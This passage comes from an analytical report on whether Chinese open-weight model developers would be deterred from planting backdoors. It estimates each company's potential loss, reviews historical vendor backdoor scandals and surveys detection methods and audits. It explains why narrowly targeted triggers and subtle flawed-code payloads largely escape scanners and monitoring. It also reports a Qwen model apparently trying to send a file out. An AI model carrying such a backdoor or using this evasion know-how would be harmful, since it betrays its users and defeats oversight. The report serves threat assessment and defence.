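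It is less clear how much Liang would mind. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match human thinking in all areas. He has also said he puts research ahead of short-term profit. DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, so even heavy use may bring in little money. A founder with these priorities might accept losing foreign sales more readily than Moonshot could. He might equally hate to see programmers around the world abandon his models, a loss that would not appear in any financial estimate.

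DeepSeek is private and does not publish accounts, so its foreign income is especially hard to judge. Mint reports that some investors have pressed it to find more ways to charge and that it is expanding its work on agents, which could produce new income. If that succeeds, DeepSeek would have more revenue at risk than it has now.

### Alibaba

Alibaba is by far the largest of the three, but most of its business has nothing to do with open-weight models. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, it took in 271.52 billion yuan (about \$40.5 billion). Its AI cloud and computing business accounted for \$9.09 billion of that, and AI-related products for \$2.67 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. AI-related products therefore brought in less than 7 percent of group revenue. If a backdoored Qwen model attacked a company in Germany, shoppers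 in Hangzhou would be unlikely to stop using Alibaba's stores.

Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that cloud revenue from "external customers" rose 64 percent. "External" means outside the Alibaba group, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect foreign demand. A Chinese carmaker that rents Alibaba's computers is an external customer, and it might well keep spending after a scandal abroad.

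A backdoor in Qwen could also damage Alibaba's cloud business. Foreign companies that rent storage and computing from Alibaba trust it with their data, and some would presumably reconsider if its model turned out to be stealing from customers. When Cohere caught a Qwen model trying to send out a file in October, the destination was an Alibaba Cloud server, so suspicion immediately extended to the cloud business. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot and would lose money if distrust spread from Qwen to other Chinese models.

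Alibaba also needs investors' confidence more than its size suggests. Heavy spending on data centers led to a net cash outflow of about \$5.1 billion in the September quarter, and the company launched a \$10 billion share sale in August. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that its shares had fallen about 40 percent over the year by November. The article attributes the fall to weak Chinese consumer demand and rising AI spending, so the fall doesn't measure what the Cohere incident cost Alibaba. The cloud figures can't show that cost either, because the quarter ended almost four weeks before Cohere announced its findings.

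### A rough estimate

A simple estimate of $L$ is the value of a company's AI business multiplied by the share of that value it would lose if people concluded that it had planted a backdoor. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, that value can be the latest valuation. For Alibaba, four quarters of AI-related sales at the September level come to about \$10.7 billion. Ten times those sales, a multiple far below what investors paid for Moonshot, is roughly \$107 billion.

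| | Value of AI business | Assumed share lost | Rough $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | \$50 billion | 40–80% | \$20–40 billion |
| DeepSeek | \$74 billion | 15–40% | \$11–30 billion |
| Alibaba | \$107 billion | 10–30% | \$11–32 billion |

The estimates of the share each company would lose are guesses. Moonshot's is the highest because the company depends on API customers, foreign growth and a coming stock sale. DeepSeek's is lower because its founder can keep funding it and much of its value may rest on its research and its place in China. Alibaba's is the lowest because many of its AI customers are probably Chinese, though the estimate leaves out any damage to the rest of its cloud business. Someone with access to the companies' accounts could easily revise any of these ranges by a factor of two.

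The three companies could lose similar amounts in dollars, but the people running them would not feel the losses equally. Losing \$20 billion might end Moonshot's hopes of a successful listing. Alibaba could lose the same amount and still have its stores, its Chinese cloud customers and most of its revenue.

Replacing the invented \$50 billion with these estimates lowers the expected loss without changing which backdoor pays. If the chances of discovery and blame, and the \$2 billion cost of suspicion, stay as they were in the worked example, then with $L$ between \$11 billion and \$40 billion the broad payload has an expected loss of \$3.7 billion to \$12.4 billion, well above its assumed \$1 billion benefit. The narrow payload's expected loss is \$38 million to \$96 million.

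## What happened to vendors after backdoor and spyware revelations

The estimates of $L$ for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba depend on guesses about how much business each would lose after a proven backdoor. No AI developer has gone through that, so the closest evidence comes from companies that sold cipher machines, firewalls, laptops, servers and security software. Most of them lost less than the deterrence claim predicts, and governments caused more of the lasting damage than customers did.

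### Customers who stayed

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 for about \$5.75 million. According to The Washington Post, the company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The rigged machines used weakened algorithms that didn't reveal the keys but let American codebreakers do in seconds some work that might otherwise have taken months. The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation because reporters obtained both the CIA's internal history and a German one.

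Customers had reasons for suspicion long before those histories leaked. According to the Post's investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald, Argentina became convinced in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working for the spy agencies, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and called the company's main product unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1986, President Reagan revealed in a speech that the United States had read Libyan messages. Iran knew that Libya used the same equipment but took no action until 1992.

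That year Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. After his release he took his suspicions to Swiss journalists. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts, including Italy, Saudi Arabia and, this time, Argentina. Iran started buying again almost immediately.

By the mid-1990s Crypto AG was no longer profitable and would have closed without money from the US government. Customers were moving from cipher machines to software, so distrust alone can't explain the decline. An ordinary owner would probably have shut the company down, but the CIA valued the intelligence more than the profit and kept it open until 2018.

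Two American companies, RSA and Juniper, got into trouble over a random-number generator called Dual EC. Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. Dual EC produces them from a secret state $s$ and two published constants, $P$ and $Q$, which are points on an elliptic curve. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of $sQ$ and uses the x-coordinate of $sP$ as its next state. Suppose the person who chose the constants knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. With a little guesswork, that person can recover $sQ$ from the output and calculate

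$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP$$

This gives the next state, and with it every number the generator will produce from then on.

Two Microsoft researchers described this weakness in 2007, but RSA kept Dual EC as the default in one of its encryption toolkits until September 2013. Press reports based on documents Edward Snowden leaked then suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness, and RSA told customers to stop using the generator. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA \$10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published the number $e$.

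After reports that RSA had taken money to weaken its product, several speakers withdrew from its annual conference in protest, but the company survived. EMC had bought RSA for about \$2.1 billion in 2006, and Dell, which later took over EMC, sold it for almost the same amount in 2020. The two prices aren't directly comparable because RSA had absorbed other businesses in between, but the sale shows that a security company could still find a buyer at about \$2 billion after such reports.

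The technical evidence was stronger in Juniper's case. In December 2015, Juniper disclosed that someone had added unauthorized code to the software in its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password take control of a firewall. The other replaced the Dual EC constant $Q$, so whoever chose the new constant could decrypt customers' private traffic. Outside researchers confirmed both changes by examining the software, but Juniper never publicly established who had made them. It released a fix with the announcement, so customers could update their firewalls instead of replacing them.

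Lenovo is a closer match in one respect, since it is a Chinese company that harmed its own customers. In 2014 it began selling laptops with Superfish, a program that put advertisements into web pages. To do this on encrypted sites, Superfish impersonated each site to the user's browser. It used the same secret key on every laptop, and a researcher extracted it in February 2015. Anyone with the key could then pose as a bank to a Lenovo owner on the same wireless network.

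Lenovo stopped installing the program and released a removal tool. In 2017 it agreed to pay \$3.5 million to settle with 32 US states. The market research firm IDC counted about 8 percent fewer Lenovo PCs shipped in the second quarter of 2015 than a year earlier, but the whole market shrank by about 12 percent, so Lenovo gained market share and remained the largest seller. This differs from the pattern among UK financial firms, which lost most when their misconduct harmed customers, as Lenovo's had directly. Lenovo's motive may have helped, since it had wanted advertising money and nobody showed that it intended the security hole.

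### What investors did

Supermicro, an American server maker, suffered a much larger immediate loss over an unproven allegation. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, citing unnamed sources, that members of the Chinese military had placed tiny chips on Supermicro's circuit boards during manufacture and that the boards had reached about 30 companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all disputed the story. Vanian (2018) reports in *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking* that the shares fell as much as 60 percent on the day the story appeared and closed down 41 percent, at \$12.60.

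Suspicion also spread to companies that had nothing to do with Supermicro's boards. Lenovo's shares fell by a fifth the next day, and shares in ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, also fell, according to Vumetric's *Chinese tech titans' share prices slump after THAT Super Micro story* (2018).

In December Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its boards and found nothing malicious. Fortune (2018), citing Reuters, identifies the firm as Nardello & Co. Supermicro had arranged the test itself, and a sample can't clear every board. But US officials, including Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, also said they had seen no supporting evidence, and no one has publicly produced one of the alleged chips. Supermicro quoted Coats and others in a later statement.

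Supermicro's customers reacted less than its investors did. On the *SMCI Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2018), six weeks after the Bloomberg story, the company's finance chief said some customers had paused in October and were starting to return. The company's later figures imply sales of more than \$900 million in the last quarter of 2018, up from about \$850 million a year earlier and above its own forecast.

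The next quarter was worse, with sales down 11 percent to \$743.5 million, short of the \$800 million to \$860 million that Supermicro (2019) had forecast. In its filing for that quarter, Supermicro attributed the fall to a market slowdown. It said only that the article and an unrelated suspension from the Nasdaq exchange "may have been factors" in the year's slower growth. For the following quarter, Supermicro (2019) expected sales of \$825 million to \$835 million, around the top of its earlier forecast. According to Capital Brief, by late 2025 the company was aiming for annual sales of at least \$33 billion, largely because of demand for AI servers.

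The fall in Supermicro's share price is a poor guide to how much business it lost. Nasdaq had suspended trading in August because the company was late with its accounts, so the shares were trading in a smaller market where prices can move sharply. Investors who already doubted the accounts may also have been quicker to sell.

SolarWinds lost a similar share of its value, although it was the victim. In December 2020 investigators found that hackers had planted a backdoor in updates to its Orion software, which companies use to monitor their networks. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected update, though the hackers broke into far fewer of them. The shares fell about 40 percent within a week, but most customers stayed, and a private investment firm bought the company for \$4.4 billion in 2025.

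These two cases are famous partly because the falls were so large. Event studies give a better idea of what usually happens. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the bad news and subtract that from what they actually did:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\hat\alpha + \hat\beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the return on the company's shares on day $t$ and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the market. The terms $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ describe how the shares normally move with the market. Researchers add up the abnormal return, $AR_t$, over the days around an announcement.

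Companies typically lose little market value after a security breach becomes public. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches at US companies and found a loss of more than 5 percent when intruders reached confidential data, but no significant effect from other breaches. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) studied 66 breaches and found an average loss of 2.1 percent over two days.

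Most of these companies were victims of an attack rather than suppliers of a flawed product. Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of software flaws and found that the supplier lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average.

The two-day and one-day figures give little indication of how long a loss lasts. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) examined this question using more than 800 data breaches. The average immediate loss was below 0.3 percent, and breached companies later performed much like similar companies without a breach. A few very large breaches were exceptions.

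At Moonshot's \$50 billion valuation, a loss of 0.6 to 5 percent would be \$300 million to \$2.5 billion. That range includes the \$2 billion assumed for suspicion alone, but is far below the \$20 billion to \$40 billion estimated for $L$. Even a 40 percent loss like SolarWinds' would be \$20 billion, the bottom of the estimate for $L$. That estimate may still be right, because deliberate betrayal is a much more serious accusation than an accidental flaw or an outside attack, but there is very little evidence for it.

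If Moonshot would lose only \$2.5 billion after being firmly blamed, and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, the expected loss from planting a broad payload falls to \$1.15 billion, barely more than the assumed \$1 billion benefit. For the narrow payload, the expected loss falls to \$21 million.

### When governments stepped in

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, lost the US market without any public proof that it had planted a backdoor. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its program had detected malware on the computer and copied the files as part of a normal scan, and that the company had then deleted them.

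Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's products, and Kaspersky reported that its North American sales fell by a quarter in 2018. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new US sales from July and software updates from the end of September. It based the ban on Russia's legal power over the company and antivirus software's deep access to computers. Kaspersky closed its US business, but its worldwide sales rose 11 percent that year, according to its unaudited figures.

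Huawei's exclusion from mobile networks had a similar basis. Australia barred it from 5G networks in 2018, and in 2020 Britain told operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. British inspectors with access to Huawei's code had found serious flaws but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. US officials claimed in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks through access points meant for the police, but they published no technical evidence.

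Congress has provided nearly \$5 billion to reimburse small American operators for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the work is still going on in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Some of those operators would presumably have kept the equipment if given the choice.

Government action also ended Crypto AG's international business, which by then had a new owner. In 2018 the CIA sold Crypto AG's remaining assets for an estimated \$50 million to \$70 million. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the foreign accounts and the brand name. He told the Post that he had dismissed the old allegations as "just rumors".

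Switzerland suspended general export licenses for encryption devices in December 2019, two months before the press reported the CIA's role. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3515/2020, B-4393/2020* (2020) announced that the court had dismissed appeals by Linde's company, Crypto International, and by a company in liquidation. Individual license applications would stay on hold until prosecutors finished investigating.

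Crypto International could not survive without exports. It said it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees, according to Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise*. Swissinfo's *Crypto International confirms mass job losses* later put the dismissals at 70. A parliamentary oversight body urged the government to grant every export application it had no clear legal reason to refuse, and prosecutors closed their case in December, Swissinfo reported.

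It's impossible to know how many foreign customers would have left anyway, because the government acted before most had the chance. The exposure of the scheme hurt Linde and his employees, who said they had known nothing about it, but the CIA had already sold the company. The risk to a company's reputation deters an owner from deception only if the owner expects to still hold the company when the deception comes out, and an owner that expects exposure can sometimes sell first.

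### Why most vendors kept their customers

Annual sales show how unusual a severe, lasting loss was.

| Company | Event | Sales before | Sales after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | Unauthorized code, December 2015 | \$4.86 billion (2015) | \$4.99 billion (2016) | +3% |
| Kaspersky | US federal ban, September 2017 | \$698 million (2017) | \$726 million (2018) | +4% |
| Supermicro | Bloomberg report, October 2018 | \$3.36 billion (year to June 2018) | \$3.50 billion (year to June 2019) | +4% |
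| SolarWinds | Infected updates, December 2020 | \$0.72 billion (2020) | \$0.72 billion (2021) | about 0% |
| Huawei | Tighter US chip controls, 2020 | 891 billion yuan (2020) | 637 billion yuan (2021) | −29% |

Totals like these can hide damage to one product. Juniper's sales of security products fell sharply in 2016, although they made up less than a tenth of its business and had been declining for years. The table also can't show how fast each company would have grown without the scandal. Even so, only Huawei's total sales collapsed. US controls cut off the advanced chips its phones needed, and it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. A loss of trust had little to do with the collapse.

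The penalties vendors faced did not match the strength of the evidence against them. Juniper's sales rose even though researchers could verify the hidden code in its firewalls, while Supermicro's shares fell by two-fifths in a day over chips that nobody could verify were on its boards. The American and British governments, which did the most to exclude Kaspersky and Huawei, acted largely on what those companies might do in the future, so they did not need to prove a past offense.

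But these cases don't show what would happen if proof of deliberate sabotage came out while the guilty company still had a large business to lose. RSA disputed the accusation, Juniper and SolarWinds said outsiders had attacked them, and Lenovo had installed adware. Crypto AG is the only one of these vendors with strong proof of a deliberate espionage backdoor, and its guilty owners had left before that proof appeared. Buyers might treat a company proven guilty much more harshly than they treated any of these vendors.

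If suspicion can harm a developer almost as much as firm blame, $S$ moves closer to $L$, the chance of firm blame, $a$, matters less, and the developer can't count on an ambiguous finding to protect it. The deterrent effect is limited, though, because Huawei and Kaspersky suffered without published proof of a backdoor, and a developer that expects suspicion whatever it does has less to gain from staying honest.

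Switching costs partly explain why customers stayed. A government that gave up Crypto AG had to replace the machines in its embassies and retrain staff, and many governments never got around to it. SolarWinds' customers had built Orion into the way they ran their networks. For Juniper's customers, installing a security update was cheaper than buying new firewalls.

Laptops don't fit this explanation well, since shoppers can choose another brand at no extra cost, yet Lenovo gained market share. Many buyers may never have heard of Superfish, or may have cared more about price. Antivirus software is also easy to replace, and Kaspersky did lose many American customers, but only after the US government warned against it. Easy switching alone seems to make a large loss possible but not likely, because customers also need to hear about the problem and believe it affects them.

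### How far AI models differ

A programmer who buys access to Kimi or DeepSeek through an API can switch away much faster than a government could replace its cipher machines, so in this respect the deterrent should be stronger for AI developers than it was for Crypto AG.

Copies already built into products are much harder to remove. Juniper and SolarWinds could send customers a repaired version, but Alibaba can't repair copies of Qwen inside other companies' products, and some users won't know they have one. Qwen3-Coder is already part of several widely used programming tools, according to a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, as reported by Help Net Security. Booz Allen argues that removing Chinese models later would cost far more than acting now. The firm sells AI testing and government technology services, so it stands to gain from that advice.

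The copies that stay in use would do little to protect the developer. Crypto AG earned money from governments that were slow to switch, but Alibaba typically earns nothing from an embedded copy of Qwen, so that copy could keep harming users after Alibaba's paying customers have left.

When customers can switch vendors easily, a scandal may not keep them away for long. Some Supermicro customers were coming back within six weeks, and Moonshot kept growing through the accusations of 2026. After a scandal, a developer might win back many buyers within a few months by releasing a cheaper or better model, unless its government customers had banned it. US agencies have already barred some Chinese models from their systems.

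Open weights would make it harder for a vendor to talk customers out of their suspicions. Argentina had to take Widman's word for what had gone wrong, and investors who sold Supermicro shares had no chip to examine. If someone published the trigger for a backdoor in Kimi K3, other people could test it on their own copies the same day. Moonshot could still deny having planted the behavior, but it could not plausibly deny that the behavior existed.

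### Cases nobody has discovered

A list of vendor scandals leaves out every backdoor that remained secret, and there is evidence that some did. After Germany left the Crypto AG partnership in the 1990s, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, according to former Western intelligence officials who spoke to the Post. The leaked histories give no details of either company.

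These gaps make planting a backdoor look riskier for a company than it is. Suppose 20 companies plant backdoors, investigators expose three, and each loses half its value while the other 17 lose nothing. Someone who studied only the exposed companies would conclude that a backdoor costs a company half its value, but the average loss across all 20 is 7.5 percent.

The missing cases probably aren't a random sample either. Superfish ran on hundreds of thousands of laptops, and SolarWinds' infected update reached thousands of networks. A backdoor aimed at one company would be much less likely to appear on the list, so the list is least informative about narrowly targeted backdoors.

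A backdoor can take decades to become a scandal, even after someone discovers it. Crypto AG's engineers found suspicious weaknesses in the 1970s, and the company fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, after he had repaired Syria's machines without permission. In his 2008 post *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that the story had circulated in European newspapers about ten years earlier. When the CIA history appeared in 2020, Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the rigging wasn't really news.

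Linde said he had felt reassured because governments were still using the machines. He assumed these governments had tested the machines thoroughly and would have stopped using them if they had found anything. Users of a popular AI model can make the same mistake if each trusts that one of the millions of others has checked it.

The record also omits cases in which a company considered a backdoor but decided the risk to its business was too great, because there was nothing for journalists to report. The deterrent's successes are therefore missing along with its worst failures, and nobody can tell from the scandals alone how many of either there have been.

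## How likely a small, targeted backdoor is to be found

Experiments give some idea of how often people miss a backdoor, which old scandals can't show. Researchers plant backdoors and count how many a detection method finds. The best methods now catch most simple backdoors in small models. Nobody appears to have published a test on the hardest case, a backdoor aimed at one company in a model as large as Kimi K3, so any value for the chance of discovery, $d$, is partly guesswork.

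### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

Testing only samples a model's behavior. Even a short prompt can take more forms than anyone could try, so testers try some and hope the rest would turn out the same way. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction $q$ of the prompts a tester might use. One random test misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that at least one test meets the behavior is therefore

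$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| How often the behavior appears | Chance that 100,000 tests meet it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 prompts | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

The formula overstates the chance of detection because it assumes every test is new. If a thousand laboratories all run the same 5,000-question benchmark, together they have asked roughly 5,000 different questions, not five million. A tester who encounters the behavior also has to recognize it.

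A trigger that only one target uses is even harder to find. Suppose it is the internal name of a company's unreleased product. Public benchmarks won't contain that name, so $q$ is zero for an outside tester, but inside the company the name might appear in half of all prompts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a language, a city and a block of network addresses among its triggers. Testers would soon try French, and they might mention Reykjavik by chance, but they would have little reason to use one organization's network addresses.

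Backdoors often fire on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, which makes accidental discovery more likely. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that in one very small model, a single piece of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Still, if the trigger is a secret product name, few outsiders would type even something close to it.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger

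An inspector who has the weights can search for the trigger instead of waiting to hit it by chance. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, presents a scanner that relies on backdoored models memorizing the examples used to train the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model fills in the rest, often with fragments of those examples. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner collects the strings that keep recurring and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from the model's usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

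The scanner caught 36 of the 41 backdoored models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would get the same result about 5 percent of the time. Someone checking 100,000 files on Hugging Face would need a much more precise figure, since a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 1,000 false leads. If the scanner were used only on a few major releases from DeepSeek or Alibaba, experts could investigate every alarm.

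These results may not carry over to the models that matter most, because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases and depends on the model having memorized its backdoor training data, which doesn't always happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorization. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses and says it may miss some types of backdoor.

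In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that an inspector knows which bad behavior to look for but not what triggers it. In one search, they took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. In 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the real trigger caused the bad behavior more often than any other candidate.

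A real inspector would not have the trigger on the list of candidates. A full search of the model's vocabulary might still find a one-token trigger, but longer triggers quickly become too numerous to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token combinations and more than $10^{22}$ five-token ones. Three methods that build candidate triggers step by step, instead of drawing them from a list, never recovered the real one.

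False alarms were also a serious problem. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97 percent of the random candidates made it label them safe, so the real trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. The team could remove most false triggers by also measuring how each candidate affected the model's internal calculations.

The backdoor in this collection that most resembles a targeted one made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt discussed him. The model otherwise behaved normally, and the backdoor had no special trigger word or phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a token search can't find this kind of backdoor and that an inspector would have to suspect the target already. Someone might notice this one by accident because Musk is famous, but would be unlikely to notice one that targeted the head of purchasing at a mid-sized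 defense supplier.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to match a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't trigger the hidden behavior, the clean model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behavior, and the two models' activations should differ most on prompts near the trigger. An inspector can then run thousands of other prompts through both models and read the ones that produce the largest differences, without knowing the trigger or the payload.

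The method worked very well on a backdoor that fired when users gushed about Harry Potter. Disagreement on the trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts, compared with less than 4 for near misses. It worked less well on a backdoor that fired only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Disagreement was about 7 standard deviations above the ordinary level for those trigger prompts and almost 4 for near misses. A backdoor aimed at one organization would probably be more like the second case.

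This method also works on behavior that the researchers did not plant. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, prompts about censored political topics ranked well above chance. But the method needs some of the inspector's prompts to be close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts among their 518 test groups, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption is reasonable if the trigger is Harry Potter or federal policy, but much less so if it is an unreleased product.

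Examining a model's activations works best when the inspector already knows a lot about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already had the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues came closer to an inspector's task by starting from a known bad action and trying to find the circumstances that triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

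### Auditing exercises

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The organizers apparently spent 20,000 hours of processor time planting the backdoors, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Entrants could download the weights, chat with the models and read their activations. They also had a much smaller model to practice on.

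*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays Jane Street's figures on how many people found the backdoors in the challenge's models. About 15 people found the one in the practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired when someone just mentioned pi. Three people worked out the full trigger and behavior of the backdoor in one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

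The contest is the best public evidence on models of this size, but it may overstate or understate how likely a backdoor is to be found. Entrants knew that each model had a backdoor and that its effect would be dramatic, while someone inspecting Kimi K3 would know neither. But most individuals can't properly run a model with 671 billion parameters, whereas a cloud company or an intelligence agency can. Access to the weights also helped. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes cracking some of the models with methods that used the weights, after prompting and examining activations had failed.

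Audits that rely on conversation alone are poor at detecting a narrow hidden goal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters to favor a particular politician only under narrow conditions, to the point of encouraging extreme harmful acts. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favored could hardly tell them from normal ones. Knowing the name helped, but the detection rate stayed low. Checking the training data revealed poisoned examples even when they were a small part of it, but the main Chinese developers don't publish their training data.

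Some backdoors are also designed to escape detection. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes one such backdoor, found no technique that reliably detected backdoors.

### Watching traffic and code

A company that runs a model can watch for a backdoor's payload without looking for its trigger. If an agent that should only edit files tries to contact an unfamiliar server, the network log will show the attempt regardless of what triggered it. Cohere noticed its Qwen model's rare behavior this way.

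Blocking outside connections is more dependable than reading logs afterward. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers an agent running in an isolated workspace with no outside connections and a saved copy to restore. A backdoor could still fire there, but it could only damage files the company can replace. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also list isolation and action logs among the defenses for agents. There seem to be no published figures on how often network monitoring catches a backdoored model, so its contribution to $d$ is hard to estimate.

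Software can also monitor a model's output for signs of a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) flags text that the model generates with unusually high and steady confidence, a sign that it is repeating a response it learned with the backdoor. This method suits backdoors that always produce the same words, but it would probably work less well on those that produce flawed code, because the code changes from task to task.

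Flawed code is the harder payload to recognize because both people and models write insecure code by accident. Suppose a model normally leaves a security hole in 10 percent of coding tasks, and a backdoor raises that to 20 percent for one customer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the customer would need to compare about 200 tasks that contain the trigger with 200 that don't. It would already have to suspect the trigger to know which tasks belong in which group. Backdoors can have larger effects, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that triggered code in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but a careful attacker might need only one vulnerability in the right file.

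### Who sees the payload fire

The sampling formula also shows why broad payloads are easier to discover. Suppose each time a payload fires, someone has a 1-in-5,000 chance of noticing and tracing the problem to the model. If the payload fires 10,000 times across many companies, the chance of discovery is 86 percent. If it fires 50 times inside one company, the chance is 1 percent. The 1-in-5,000 figure is invented, but the gap doesn't depend much on it. Even if people were ten times as likely to notice, the narrow payload would have only about a 10 percent chance of being discovered.

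People who see a narrow payload may not recognize it as the result of a backdoor. A programmer who finds a hole in a login page normally fixes it and moves on. After a break-in, investigators may establish that the attackers used that hole without asking which model wrote the code. Even a company that traces the hole to a backdoored model may prefer not to disclose it.

Unlike a customer of a hosted service, a victim that suspects an open-weight model can run the same prompts through the same weights, if it kept a record of the agent's session. The backdoor should activate again, for the victim and for anyone else with a copy, so one alert victim could expose even a very narrow backdoor.

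### Weights as permanent evidence

Many companies and researchers work closely with published weights. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Qwen models were the basis for 69 percent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026. With so many people handling the same files, it seems natural to expect one of them to find a backdoor.

The expectation that outsiders will find a backdoor holds fairly well for open-source software, but Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that it carries over poorly to language models, since nobody can read weights the way a reviewer reads code. People who adapt Qwen mostly check whether it does their own task well and may never search for a trigger. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge the view that even a slightly higher risk of detection could discourage a dishonest developer, but they warn that openness can give users a false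 sense of security.

That assessment applies to current tools. Old releases will still be available to check when better tools arrive, and the developer can't know in advance what a future scanner will look for. But someone has to bother to run it, and by then most users will have moved on to newer models.

### A defensible range for $d$

For a broad payload, a $d$ of 30 to 95 percent over several years seems defensible. The upper half of that range fits a payload with conspicuous effects, such as contacting an unknown server or putting the same odd flaw in thousands of programs. The lower end fits a payload that only makes ordinary mistakes somewhat more common, since many people could encounter those mistakes without noticing a pattern.

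We can estimate the chance that a narrow payload is discovered by adding up the ways it could happen. In the earlier example of an operation against one company, the target had a 9 percent chance of adopting the model and using it for the right kind of work. If a victim has a 5 percent chance of tracing the harm to the model, discovery by the victim adds about 0.5 percent. Suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that someone builds a good enough scanner within ten years and, if so, a 10 percent chance that anyone runs it on this release and publishes the results. That adds 3 percent, for a total of about 3.5 percent.

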